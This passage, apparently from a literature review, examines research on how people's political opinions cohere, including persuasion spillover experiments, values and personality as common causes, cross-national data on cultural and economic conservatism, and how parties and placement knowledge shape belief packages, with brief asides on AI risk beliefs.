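The result for elites is less certain than the pooled result. Their estimated spillover was 6.4 percent of the direct effect, with an interval from about −26 to 26 percent, so the experiment could have missed a spillover of one fifth. The study is good evidence that ordinary people did not generalize much from these op-eds, but it cannot show that elites generalize no more than the public does.

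### More closely related opinions

Coppock and Green also studied opinions that are more closely related than those on taxes and veterans' hospitals. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For some respondents, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 points when they repeated the study with 2,954 people. It had no clear effect on views about whether officials with religious objections could refuse marriage licences to same-sex couples, whether the Constitution should ban same-sex marriage, or whether schools should allow or require prayer. The correlations among all these answers ranged from .3 to .7.

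Coppock and Green describe all the effects on the other questions as close to zero and insignificant, but their table doesn't fully match that description. In the first survey, support for a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage rose by 0.22 points, half the size of the direct effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The larger repeat found a rise of only 0.05. One of the eight estimates was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from spillover. In the repeat, people who had read about religious employers were 3.8 percentage points less willing to excuse local officials.

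The design also has a problem, because adding religious convictions to the question changed what people were asked and so may not have changed any belief. Someone could consistently think that a devout employer should have a right that other employers lack. Their answer would depend on the version they saw, but they would have no reason to answer the later questions differently.

Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White (2018) changed a belief more clearly. They showed people graphs of income inequality in the United States. On some graphs the vertical axis ran from 0 to 100, which made the increase look small, and on others it covered only the range of the data, which made the increase look dramatic. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased was 26 percentage points higher among those who saw the second kind, and 23 points higher when Coppock and Green repeated the study. But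 these people did not clearly see the economic system as less fair. Their scores on a scale of this attitude were 0.18 standard deviations lower in the original study and 0.07 lower in the repeat, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Both changes were in the direction that reasoning would predict, so a small effect remains possible. The two beliefs are also less closely connected than they first appear, because a person who thinks large incomes are a just reward for hard work can learn that the gap has grown and still call the system fair.

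### Objections to the inference

Coppock and Green concede that the people they persuaded may have been the least constrained. Someone whose opinions support one another may reject the op-ed because accepting it would mean revising several of them, while someone whose opinions are unconnected can change one and keep the rest. An experiment would then find no spillover because the people with connected beliefs never changed their minds. The inequality study partly addresses this concern, since it changed many people's beliefs, but a rise of about 25 points still leaves most people's beliefs unchanged.

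The op-ed results offer mixed support for this objection. Elites, whose opinions were the most strongly correlated, moved about half as far as the Mechanical Turk workers on the issues the op-eds covered. But the Lucid respondents moved almost as little as the elites, and their opinions on different issues were uncorrelated. Research on individual belief systems is also mixed. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024), which had not yet been peer-reviewed, used a task designed to map the connections each person sees among their own attitudes. Attitudes with more connections were more stable over time, as the objection requires. But the paper also cites an experiment by Brandt and Vallabha (2023) in which central attitudes were no harder to change by persuasion than peripheral ones. That experiment covered only policy issues, so it left out party loyalties, which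 may be the most central attitudes.

Another possibility is that the op-eds did not change readers' general view of government. A reader may conclude that veterans' hospitals are badly run and still think the same of government as a whole. This fits one of the three diagrams that Coppock and Green's results allow, where a belief system shapes both attitudes but the information does not affect that system. Their experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if someone's view of government changed. Kyle Peyton's experiments (2020) came closer to testing that. According to Coppock and Green, Peyton changed people's trust in government, but their views on redistribution stayed the same.

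Even a careful reasoner might change a general view very little after reading one article. Someone might judge the government by its average record on twenty programmes and rely on that average when judging any one of them. If an op-ed lowers their rating of veterans' hospitals by one point, the average falls by a twentieth of a point, so their opinion of the railways should fall by no more than that. A spillover of that size would be 5 percent of the direct effect, which is inside the interval that Coppock and Green report. Their data are therefore consistent with both this person and someone who never connects the two programmes.

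The op-ed results are therefore evidence against one kind of reasoning, in which a person who changes their mind on one issue makes a large adjustment on another. They provide less evidence about weak inferences from one example among many. More tightly connected beliefs, such as AI risk premises linked by the rules of probability, could behave differently.

### An experiment that did find spillover

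Most earlier experiments had narrow effects too. Coppock and Green cite Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), who showed people short arguments from US senators against wasteful spending. The arguments mostly changed people's preferences only about the kind of spending targeted. The exception is an experiment by Broockman and Kalla, in which conversations about transgender rights also affected opinions on gay rights.

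In Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), canvassers in South Florida talked with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes and encouraged them to take other people's perspectives. The study involved 56 canvassers and 501 voters. A control group heard about recycling instead, according to PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016), and both groups answered online surveys from three days to three months later. The conversations reduced prejudice for the full three months. They also increased support for a law against discrimination, even after voters had heard arguments against it, according to the abstract quoted in *Gay persuasion update* (2016).

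Some of the voters may have reasoned that if discrimination against transgender people is wrong, discrimination against gay people is wrong for the same reason. But the conversation could also have affected both opinions directly, since imagining life as a member of one unpopular group is practice for imagining life as a member of another. Coppock and Green's argument implies that this case cannot be decisive, because too many causal explanations are compatible with an effect on both attitudes. Still, the conversations suggest that the range of opinions affected may depend on the kind of persuasion. A ten-minute conversation about how it feels to be judged may affect something more general than an article on railway subsidies does.

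### Spillover in panel surveys

Researchers can also detect spillover without an experiment by surveying the same people repeatedly. They use a statistical model to predict each person's attitudes from that person's lasting characteristics and from events that affected everyone. They then check whether an unexpected change in one attitude precedes unexpected changes in others.

Such estimates exist for 86,816 people whom the British Election Study's internet panel interviewed between 2014 and 2019. Most of the spillovers among five attitudes to politics were small, and all faded within months. The largest was from people's confidence in their own ability to take part in politics to their sense of a duty to vote. When a person's confidence rose by one standard deviation more than expected, their sense of duty was a quarter of a standard deviation lower a month later. Yet people who were generally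 more confident also tended to feel a stronger duty to vote.

It is hard to think of an inference that would lead from more confidence to less duty. A rise in trust in members of Parliament was also followed by a slight fall in satisfaction with British democracy, a similarly strange but smaller effect. These patterns may reflect how people answer repeated surveys. The model also assumes that unexpected changes in different attitudes never coincide and that any spillover arrives later, so it could miss an inference that a person draws immediately.

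Applied to the US General Social Survey, the same method showed modest spillovers among party loyalty, ideological labels and opinions on immigration and government spending. Party loyalty had the most influence, mainly on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Opinions on specific issues had little effect on one another, which is consistent with the op-ed experiment, although that experiment used a very different method.

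### How elites could have consistent opinions

In these results, elites' opinions on different issues were correlated, but changing one opinion did not noticeably change the others. Two imaginary groups of four people show how this is possible. Each pair of numbers gives one person's support for policies A and B on a ten-point scale. Everyone then hears an argument that raises their support for A by one point.

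| | Support for A and B before | Support for A and B after | Correlation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 2), (6, 6) | (3, 3), (3, 7), (7, 3), (7, 7) | 0 |
| Second group | (2, 2), (2, 2), (6, 6), (6, 6) | (3, 2), (3, 2), (7, 6), (7, 6) | 1 |

In the first group, people's views of A did not predict their views of B, yet everyone who came to view A more favorably came to view B more favorably by the same amount. In the second group, people's views of A predicted their views of B perfectly, but their views of B stayed the same when their views of A changed.

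The correlation in the second group survived because the argument shifted everyone's opinion equally. Real arguments persuade only some people. If elites kept changing their minds on one issue at a time, their opinions would gradually become less correlated, unless something restored the correlation.

Elites may have done their reasoning earlier. As a student, a congressional aide might have formed a view of government and derived opinions on taxes, railways and banks from it. Years later, an op-ed about railways might change one of those opinions without prompting the aide to rethink the others. Experiments on how people revise their opinions cannot rule out this earlier reasoning.

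Coppock and Green suggest instead that other people keep elites consistent. To test part of this idea, they asked people whether they preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted to change federal spending on education. In one survey 30 percent contradicted themselves, usually by wanting a smaller government that spent more on education, and in another 24 percent did. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to a random half of these people. They then asked about five other areas of spending: Social Security, Medicare, health care for low-income families, defence and foreign aid.

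The reminder made people who preferred a smaller government less keen on spending in those five areas. On a scale from −1, for cuts everywhere, to 1, for increases everywhere, their average fell from .32 to .14 in one survey and from .23 to .08 in the other, so they still leaned towards more spending. Very few people had contradicted themselves in the other direction, so the estimates for them were too imprecise to be informative.

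Coppock and Green propose that party leaders, interest groups and commentators correct politicians in this way every day, though much less politely, but they did not test the idea on politicians. It is also unclear why the reminder worked. It put a general principle next to a specific opinion, as McGuire's questionnaire showed students related statements, and that may have been enough to start people reasoning. People also learned from it that someone had noticed their inconsistency, and some may have changed their later answers to avoid a second reminder.

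## Shared values and dispositions

Coppock and Green's op-eds may not have changed readers' general view of government, even if that view shaped their opinions on each issue. That influence would be vertical constraint, in which a general value or principle shapes many specific opinions, rather than specific opinions shaping one another. For example, someone who thinks other countries respect only strength might favour both a larger army and a new missile.

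If a value is the only reason that two opinions go together, and its effects are linear, then

correlation between the opinions = correlation of the value with the first × correlation of the value with the second.

A value that correlates at .60 with each of two opinions would produce a correlation of .36 between them. Among people who hold the value equally strongly, the two opinions would not correlate at all. A value with a weaker influence, correlating at .20 with each opinion, would produce a correlation of only .04.

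### Postures and core values

Converse found that ordinary Americans' opinions on foreign policy predicted one another poorly. In 1987 Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley proposed looking instead for connections between general and specific beliefs. In their hierarchical model, opinions on specific policies, such as defence spending, depend on postures, which are general beliefs about how the government should act abroad. Postures depend in turn on core values about the international community. Few people know enough to assess a weapons system, but nearly anyone can judge whether it suits the foreign policy they want. *Foreign-Policy Belief Systems in Comparative Perspective* (Hurwitz et al., 1993) later applied the model in Costa Rica.

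Peffley and Hurwitz's *Report on Foreign Policy Items, 1987 Pilot Study* describes a national test of whether people's general postures toward foreign affairs predict their opinions on specific policies. Militarism here means a preference for toughness and military strength over negotiation, anti-communism means distrust of the Soviet Union and its allies, and isolationism means a wish to avoid foreign entanglements of any kind. Militarism and anti-communism predicted opinions on a wide range of policies, while isolationism mattered mainly for policies that would involve the United States directly abroad. In earlier local surveys in Minnesota and Kentucky, militarism and anti-communism had predicted opinions on defence spending and nuclear arms better than party loyalty or a liberal or conservative label did. Postures had also predicted whether people in the local surveys thought the threat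 of war had grown, but they predicted such judgments poorly in the national survey.

Militarism correlated at only .20 with ideological labels, and the postures were unrelated to party loyalty. The postures seem to have organized opinions on foreign policy without tying them to a wider ideology. This fits the weak correlations Converse found between foreign and domestic opinions.

The general questions sometimes came close to asking about the policies themselves. One asked whether the United States should go to the brink of war to preserve its military dominance, and a person who agrees has practically endorsed a large defence budget. Peffley and Hurwitz noticed a similar overlap between two of their postures. A question about getting tougher with Russia, meant to measure anti-communism, correlated at .45 with militarism, while the other anti-communism questions correlated at about .30. They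 recommended dropping it because it asked about toughness as well as Russia.

*Structure and Consistency in Public Opinion* (Feldman, 1988) examined the role of core beliefs and values in public opinion. Feldman's earlier *Report on Values in the 1983 Pilot Study* (1983) shows how to test that role in domestic politics. In the pilot study, 314 people said how far they agreed with statements about equality, economic individualism (roughly, the belief that hard work brings success) and free enterprise. Feldman used their answers to predict 22 measures of policy opinion, adjusting for party loyalty, ideological label, income, education, gender and race.

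Equality was the most consistent predictor across a wide range of issues. Individualism predicted only five of the 22 measures, four of which concerned economic policy and redistribution. Support for free enterprise predicted none, although one of its statements, that government should not interfere with business, sounds much like a policy opinion. This makes the result for equality more credible, because it shows that agreement with a broad political statement does not always predict specific opinions. However, people differed less on free enterprise than on the other two values, which made it harder for that scale to predict anything.

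One problem with the equality scale, reported in *Evaluation of new equality items* (Feldman 1987), was that its best questions seemed to measure support for redistribution more than support for equal opportunity. A person's view of redistribution will predict their view of welfare spending because the two questions partly measure the same thing.

Equality and militarism each shape opinions in one area of politics, so neither can explain a package of views on welfare, abortion and war. In *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion*, Goren, Schoen and colleagues (2016) argue that two broader values guide opinions in every major area: self-transcendence, which is concern for other people, and conservation, which covers tradition, conformity and security.

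### The need for security and certainty

In 1950 Theodor Adorno and colleagues suggested that a person's political, economic and social convictions often form one broad pattern that expresses deep trends in personality. John Jost and colleagues (2003) brought together several later versions of this idea. *Rigidity of the Economic Right?* (Malka and Soto, 2015) describes the resulting theory, which attributes conservatism to needs for security and certainty, including a dislike of ambiguity, sensitivity to threat and a wish for order. Right-wing cultural policies protect traditions, and right-wing economic policies protect the existing economic hierarchy from disruptive reform, so both should appeal to people with these needs. If the theory is right, cultural and economic conservatism should go together in most places, even among people who ignore politics.

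But left-wing economic policies offer security too. A worker who fears change might want the government to uphold traditional marriage and also to guarantee a pension. Malka and Soto found that research on ordinary citizens consistently linked these needs to traditional cultural views. The results for economic views were mixed, with some studies linking the needs to right-wing views, some to left-wing views, and others finding almost no relationship.

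### Cultural and economic opinions in 99 nations

*Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017; in print 2019) is the largest test of whether the two kinds of conservatism go together. It used World Values Survey data from 325,802 respondents in 229 national samples, collected in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. The cultural questions covered sexual morality (abortion and homosexuality), immigration, and women's place in the workforce. The economic questions covered social welfare, including income inequality, and whether private owners or the government should run business and industry.

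Malka and colleagues paired each of three cultural measures with each of two economic measures and calculated the correlation for each of the six pairs within every nation that had the data. A positive correlation means that people with right-wing cultural views tended to have right-wing economic views. The table gives the percentage of nations with a statistically significant correlation in each direction, as a range across the six pairs.

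| Nations | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.4 to 20.8 | 34.0 to 58.0 |
| Formerly communist | 0.0 to 7.4 | 51.9 to 84.0 |
| All others | 10.0 to 27.5 | 22.5 to 46.4 |

For all six pairs, right-wing cultural views correlated with left-wing economic views in more nations than they did with right-wing economic views. The average correlations were negative but small. Adjusting for sex, age, education and income left some of the pooled relationships slightly negative and others close to zero. Several opinions were measured with a single question, and the two social welfare questions correlated at only .22 on average. Noise therefore probably weakened the correlations, but it would not turn positive correlations negative in many nations.

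Malka and colleagues describe the more common pattern as a contrast between protection and freedom. People at one end want the government to protect both their way of life and their standard of living, while people at the other want it to leave both alone. In the right–left pattern familiar from American politics, the right combines cultural protection with economic freedom, and the left combines cultural freedom with economic protection.

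The surveys from 2005 onwards also measured needs for security and certainty, by asking people how much they valued things like tradition, security and new experiences. People with stronger needs had more right-wing views in all five analyses of cultural opinions and more left-wing views in all four analyses of economic ones. People with more education or income were further left on culture and further right on economics. Poor people have an interest in redistribution whatever their tolerance for ambiguity, so some of the protection–freedom pattern may come from people's circumstances rather than their temperament.

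The right–left pattern appeared mainly among people who were interested in politics and considered it important. Even among them, it appeared mainly in more developed countries and countries with less traditional views of sexual morality, where the relationship was only flat or slightly positive. The relationship tended to be slightly negative in the other groups. If a psychological need alone joined the two halves of conservatism, people who paid no attention to politics should have shown the pattern too.

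### A trait that predicts half a package

In an earlier study from 2014, Malka, Soto and two colleagues compared the same needs, for security and certainty, with the political views of more than 70,000 people in 51 nations. They report that people with stronger needs fairly consistently held conservative cultural views and tended to place themselves on the right, but overall leaned slightly to the left on economics. The needs consistently predicted right-wing economic views only among politically engaged people in nations where people commonly organized their opinions from right to left.

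Suppose the trait correlates at .30 with right-wing cultural views in two countries, but its correlation with right-wing economic views is −.10 in the first and .10 in the second. By the formula for vertical constraint, the trait adds −.03 to the correlation between the two kinds of opinion in the first country and .03 in the second. People in both countries have the trait, so it cannot be the reason that the package forms in one and not the other. Something else must determine which economic views the trait leads to.

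Malka and Soto think that following politics leads people who want security to adopt conservative economic views. These people are first drawn to traditional cultural views. If they follow politics closely, they learn that such views are called conservative, come to think of themselves as conservatives, and then adopt the economic positions that conservatives are supposed to hold. An experiment by Johnston and Wronski (2013) supports the last step. Americans with strong needs for security and certainty favoured right-wing cultural policies with or without a party label, but they were more likely to favour right-wing economic policies when told these were typical of the Republican Party.

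A disposition could split a package of AI risk beliefs in a similar way. Distrust of large institutions might lead someone to expect AI companies to be careless, but also to oppose giving a government agency power over those companies. If people who expect carelessness usually support such an agency, distrust does not explain why the two views go together, even if it strongly predicts the first.

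### The case for a common root

Defenders of a common psychological root can point to studies in which social and economic conservatism were similarly related to psychological traits. Costello and Lilienfeld (2020), in *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, cite four, including one by Azevedo and colleagues (2019), and note that such results are especially common in politically engaged samples. According to Jost, Federico and Napier (2009), this is because people can choose the ideology that best satisfies their needs only if they know which ideologies are available, and engaged people know more about them. Engaged people may also better understand the historical and philosophical connections between cultural and economic conservatism.

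This would explain why needs for security and certainty don't predict the economic views of people who ignore politics. But in the 51-nation study, those people tended to lean left on economics if they had strong needs of this kind. Ignorance should produce answers closer to random, as in Converse's black and white model, not a consistent preference for the opposite side.

Another defence is that the needs lead people to support whatever economic order they are used to. In formerly communist countries, that order involved extensive government control, so a person who valued stability might well prefer left-wing economics. Jost and others have found that the needs are more strongly linked to left-wing economic views there. This explains only some of the results from the 99 nations, because even outside the formerly communist countries, significant negative correlations were considerably more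 common than positive ones for four of the six pairs.

Broader evidence for a link between fear and the right is mixed. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, cite a meta-analysis that found a small to moderate association between threat and right-wing beliefs, but drew about three quarters of its data from the United States. Brandt and colleagues compared six kinds of threat with five measures of political belief among 60,378 people in 56 countries. Of the 30 associations, six linked more threat to more right-wing beliefs, nine linked it to more left-wing beliefs, and 15 were not statistically significant.

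The results differed by type of threat and by country. People who worried about war and terrorism tended to be more conservative on cultural questions, while people who had gone without food, medicine or income were further left on economic ones. Americans who worried most about violence placed themselves further to the right than those who worried least, by 13 percent of the scale, while in Kazakhstan the most worried were further to the left by 10 percent. Among Americans, each of the other five threats was associated with slightly more left-wing views. A researcher who had studied only violence in the United States would have found good support for the theory.

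Costello and Lilienfeld tried to separate the psychological sources of social and economic conservatism in three online samples with a total of 1,487 Americans. In the first sample, the two kinds of conservatism correlated at .53. Social conservatism correlated at .47 with a preference for obedient and respectful children over independent ones, a common measure of authoritarianism. Economic conservatism correlated with it at only .17. To see how economic conservatism relates to authoritarianism among people who are equally conservative on social issues, calculate

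(.17 − .47 × .53) ÷ (1 − .53²) = −.11.

The association between economic conservatism and authoritarianism changed sign. Among people with the same social views, those who were more conservative on economics were slightly less authoritarian. The association between social conservatism and authoritarianism rose from .47 to .53. Economic conservatism also became a negative predictor of dogmatism in the second sample and of belief in a dangerous world in the third.

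This is evidence against the simplest version of a common root. If social and economic conservatism were just two noisy measures of one underlying trait, each would still contain some information about the trait after adjusting for the other, so both coefficients would stay positive. But some of the psychological measures overlap with social conservatism. For example, a preference for obedient children is itself a traditional view. This overlap could make the economic coefficient negative even if the common root existed.

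There are other reasons for caution. In the third sample, the economic coefficient for authoritarianism was close to zero. People in the second and third samples placed themselves on social and economic conservatism with one question each, and the two answers correlated at .76 and .81. When two predictors are that similar, a small difference between them can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Before the adjustment, belief in a dangerous world correlated at .21 with social conservatism and .12 with economic conservatism, a modest difference.

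A larger problem for the theory is that these two traits would account for little of the .53 correlation between social and economic conservatism in the first sample. Multiplying each trait's unadjusted correlations with the two kinds of conservatism gives the correlation it would produce between them. This is about .08 for authoritarianism (.47 × .17) and .02 for a need for definite answers (.24 × .07). Correcting for noise in the two trait measures raises these figures only slightly, to about .12 and .02.

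### Party loyalty and reported values

A value can correlate with an opinion because the opinion came first. Someone who wants the government to pay for their medical treatment may start to agree that society should be more equal. Feldman acknowledged that his data offered no obvious way to test whether people's policy preferences had shaped their values.

Party loyalty could also shape values. Researchers can compare the two directions by interviewing the same people repeatedly. If values shape party loyalty, people who value equality at the first interview should become more loyal to the Democrats by the second. If party loyalty shapes values, people who are loyal to the Democrats at the first interview should come to value equality more. Paul Goren tested both hypotheses in *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005) and concluded that party loyalty shaped the values people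 reported.

The values would still matter. A Democrat might adopt the principle of equality from the party and then reason from it to a view on housing aid. The principle would work like one of Converse's crowning postures, and its link to the housing view would be real vertical constraint, but the package would have begun with social learning. Adjusting for party loyalty in a regression, as Feldman did, shows whether a value predicts opinions among people with the same loyalty, but not where they got the value.

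In the older surveys, equality and individualism were only somewhat related to party loyalty in 1983, and militarism and anti-communism were unrelated to it in 1987. Parties were therefore probably not the main source of these beliefs at the time. They may matter more now, because Americans' opinions have become more consistent since the 1970s.

### Evidence for a value explanation

A researcher who wants to explain a package of opinions by a value has to measure the value without asking about those opinions. Questions about raising children do this better than questions about redistribution, although even they overlap with some cultural opinions. For the same reason, a researcher studying AI risk beliefs cannot measure general pessimism by asking whether humanity will mishandle AI. Questions about subjects unrelated to technology would be better.

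The value must also exist before the opinions. In one of Peffley and Hurwitz's local studies, militarism at one interview predicted opinions on fighting terrorism at a later one better than party loyalty or ideology did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation within a single survey, but people may already have held those opinions at the first interview. Studies that start in childhood can largely avoid this problem. Malka and Soto cite one by Fraley and colleagues (2012), which followed people from birth to age 18 and found early characteristics that predicted later conservatism. But it combined cultural and economic opinions in one score, so it could not show whether these characteristics predicted both.

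Finally, the value should have similar effects in different places, even where parties and commentators combine opinions differently. *The Structure of Foreign Policy Attitudes in Transatlantic Perspective* reports that answers to foreign policy questions form the same four clusters in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The clusters are therefore less likely to be an accident of American party politics. But they show only which answers go together, not that a value produced them. All four countries are also wealthy Western democracies, and in the 99-nation study the expected link between cultural and economic conservatism was most clearly missing in countries outside that group.

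## Learning which opinions go together

In the 99-nation study, cultural and economic conservatism went together mainly among people who followed politics. We would expect this if people learn the combination from others. Later research has examined each step of the diffusion that Converse described, from writers and politicians assembling a package of opinions to other people learning and adopting it.

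### Writers and party coalitions

In *Listening to the Coalition Merchants*, the political scientist Hans Noel follows Converse in tracing ideologies to a narrow group of intellectuals. He argues that their ideas strongly influence which groups and causes party leaders bring together. The newsletter Slow Boring describes coalition merchants as people who propose ideas about what should go with what. One of its examples is *Grand New Party*, a 2008 book by Ross Douthat and Reihan Salam. Years before Donald Trump ran for president, works like this one suggested that Republicans should restrict immigration and try less hard to cut the welfare state.

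Noel coded the positions that writers took in magazines and newspapers between 1830 and 1990 so that he could compare writers with parties. According to Econlib (2011), he sampled major commentators at twenty-year intervals and used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many separate opinions. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal had done something similar with votes in Congress. Bengtsson (2021), summarizing Noel's work, notes that nothing in principle requires a country's politics to fit on a single scale, although American politics largely does.

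*Ideology Reshaping Party*, a draft chapter of Noel's 2013 book, reports that a strong division between liberal and conservative writers emerged in the 1950s. Liberals supported the New Deal's economic programmes, favoured civil rights and were sceptical of the Cold War, while conservatives took the opposite position on all three.

The parties did not yet divide this way. In 1949–50, and still in 1969–70, members of the House of Representatives formed three voting blocs: Republicans, Northern Democrats and Southern Democrats. The 1949 vote that elected a Democratic Speaker split perfectly by party, but the 1965 vote to create Medicare divided both Republicans and Southern Democrats, some of whom joined the Northern Democrats in favour. Between 1940 and 1980, votes on welfare, labour, civil rights, immigration, abortion and most foreign policy tended to divide liberals from conservatives within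 each party. Over the following decades, the parties changed until they matched the coalitions that writers had described in the 1950s.

Noel thinks the writers' ideology first disrupted the parties and then reshaped them. Party-line voting was common in the nineteenth century, when writers' opinions had little structure. It declined as those opinions became more organized, and recovered only after the parties began to adopt the new coalitions.

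This order of events fits Noel's explanation but does not prove it. Writers may have been describing an alliance that activists and politicians were already forming. Samples taken twenty years apart cannot show who moved first if both groups moved within a few years of each other. In many states, Democratic platforms were already more liberal on civil rights than Republican ones by the mid-to-late 1940s. Most conservative Democrats came from the South, so regional interests and culture could have influenced both the writers and the politicians.

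Voters may have limited which packages of positions the parties could adopt. *Racial Realignment and the Roots of Contemporary Polarization* (O'Brian, 2020) argues that the parties divided more easily over abortion and gun control in the 1980s and 1990s because their voters had already divided over civil rights in the 1960s. On this account, a party leader choosing a position on abortion had to consider supporters whom the conflict over civil rights had already brought together. A writer who proposed a different package might have found no party able to adopt it.

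### Opinion cascades in parallel worlds

History happened only once, so nobody can check whether the American parties could have taken each other's side of an issue. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tried to answer a smaller version of this question by running the same process several times. They recruited 2,271 Democrats and Republicans online and randomly assigned them to ten separate "worlds". Participants gave their opinions on 20 statements about unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies.

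In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far. Their answers updated this information for the next person in the same world. In the other two worlds, participants answered without knowing what anyone else had said.

Among people who identified strongly with a party, social influence widened the average gap between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement from about 10 percentage points to 29. But for 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others. In two worlds, for example, Democrats favoured a proposal about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, while in two others the parties took the opposite positions.

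The first people to answer had a lot of influence on those who followed. In each world, the party gap among the first ten participants correlated at .67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence was a weaker predictor, although the article reports its correlation with the outcome as .18 in one place and .43 in another.

The experiment also produced packages of opinions. Of the 190 pairs of issues, 129 had a statistically significant correlation in at least one of the eight worlds with influence. Yet the correlations in one world explained, on average, only 3 percent of the variation in the correlations in another. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think that life would be better in 100 years, but in a third they were more likely to.

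If early Democrats happen to agree with two statements, later Democrats will tend to agree with both and later Republicans will tend to reject both. Opinions about cryptocurrencies and the distant future could therefore become correlated without anyone seeing a connection between them. Party loyalty is then a common cause of both opinions, as a value is in vertical constraint, but chance determines which opinions it connects.

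Macy and colleagues ran a second experiment, framed as a game, with 2,310 people. Before giving their own opinion on a statement, participants chose an explanation for why their party might hold its position. They then predicted which party would be more likely to agree in a separate survey, with a chance to win $100 for accuracy. Influence was weaker in this version. The gap between the parties in the worlds without influence now predicted the outcome better than the first ten participants did, with correlations of .69 and .42. Apparently, early answers matter less when people think about why an issue might appeal to a party.

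These experiments show that a package of opinions can arise largely by accident, but they don't show how often real ones do. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people had firm views, and asked participants to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, which makes an early lead harder to reverse. Real parties also contain organized groups that would object to many accidental positions. If the Democrats had come out against trade unions, for example, the unions would have objected long before the position became established.

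### Placement knowledge and stable opinions

Once the parties have taken sides, people can learn which opinions go together. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) measured this learning by testing placement knowledge. It used surveys that ask people to place themselves, the parties and the presidential candidates on the same scale for each issue. A person passed on an issue if they placed the Democrat as more liberal than the Republican, by any margin. Answering "don't know" or putting both at the same point counted as a failure. People had to pass in two separate interviews, which reduced the number who passed by guessing.

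In one of the surveys, 475 Americans gave their opinions in 1972 and again in 1976 on four economic issues: higher taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, government health insurance and aid to minorities. Freeder and colleagues combined each person's opinions into a single score for each year and calculated how well the 1972 scores predicted the 1976 ones.

| Issues on which people placed the candidates correctly | Share of people (percent) | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 scores |
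|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | .36 |
| One | 25 | .55 |
| Two | 13 | .54 |
| Three | 20 | .79 |
| Four | 8 | .88 |

General political knowledge mattered much less. The correlation was .57 among the least informed fifth and .67 among the most informed fifth. This may be why Achen and others found that sophistication had so little effect on stability. A person can know the length of a senator's term without knowing which candidate favours government health insurance, and only the second fact shows which side holds that opinion.

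The pattern was similar across six sets of four economic questions from American and British surveys. The average correlation was .34 among people who placed the parties or candidates correctly on none of the issues and .82 among those who placed them correctly on all four.

These results also bear on the dispute over measurement error. Combining several questions made scores more stable among people with placement knowledge but made almost no difference among those without it. If bad wording had made stable opinions look unstable, combining questions should have made everyone's scores more stable. Freeder and colleagues therefore conclude that most of the instability comes from people's opinions and not from the questions.

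Freeder and colleagues compared different issues for the same person, because people who know where the parties or candidates stand might also pay more attention to surveys, be older or be more loyal to a party. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue if they could place the parties or candidates on it. A lasting trait such as attentiveness cannot explain this difference, because it would affect all of a person's answers.

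### Agreement with one's own party

Knowing the parties' positions usually went with stable opinions only if people agreed with their own party. *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Turney, 2021) reports how strongly people's answers on a single issue correlated between interviews in the American surveys. The average correlation was .36 among people who didn't know the parties' positions, .73 among those who knew them and agreed with their own party, and .26 among those who knew them but disagreed. Abortion was an exception, at .76 even among those who disagreed with their party.

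Freeder and colleagues think this makes expertise an unlikely explanation for the stability, because an expert on health insurance should have a stable view of it whether or not their party shares that view. The pattern suggests that many people's opinions are stable because they follow their party's positions.

But some of the instability among people who disagree with their party could come from how the researchers identified them. Suppose 100 people know where the parties stand and never change their minds. Ninety agree with their party, ten disagree, and everyone has a 10 percent chance of reporting the wrong side in any interview. In the first interview, 18 people will appear to disagree with their party, but nine of them will actually agree with it and have misreported their opinion. Only about nine of the 18 will report disagreement again, while about 73 of the 82 who appeared to agree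 will report agreement again. The people who appeared to disagree would then seem to be answering at random, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

Freeder and colleagues used the agreement condition to estimate how many people have stable opinions. Depending on the survey, between 25 and 50 percent of Americans had enough placement knowledge to be in a group with moderately stable views. On any given issue, 70 to 80 percent of people with placement knowledge also agreed with their party, which lowers the estimate to between 20 and 40 percent. If the agreement condition partly reflects misreporting, the final estimate is somewhat too low.

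The paper takes no position on whether knowing where the parties stand causes stable opinions. People may learn their party's position and adopt it. They may accept arguments only from their own side, and so hear consistent reasons for one position. Or they may already have a stable opinion on an issue they care about, and find out where the parties stand in order to choose between them.

### Placement knowledge and constraint

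Opinions can be stable without being related to each other, so Turney also tested whether placement knowledge predicts constraint. He calculated the correlations between Americans' opinions on pairs of issues, separately for people who could place both the parties and the candidates on both issues and for everyone else. The average correlations in 2012 were as follows.

| General political knowledge | Could place both issues | Could not |
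|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | .35 | .04 |
| Highest fifth | .48 | .11 |

Well-informed people who did not know where the parties and candidates stood had almost no constraint, while poorly informed people who did know had a fair amount. Surveys going back to 1972 gave similar results. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that constraint comes mainly from thinking hard about politics, since people who do that should also score well on general knowledge. Social learning fits the results better, although people who already have consistently liberal or conservative opinions may also find it easier to work out where the parties stand.

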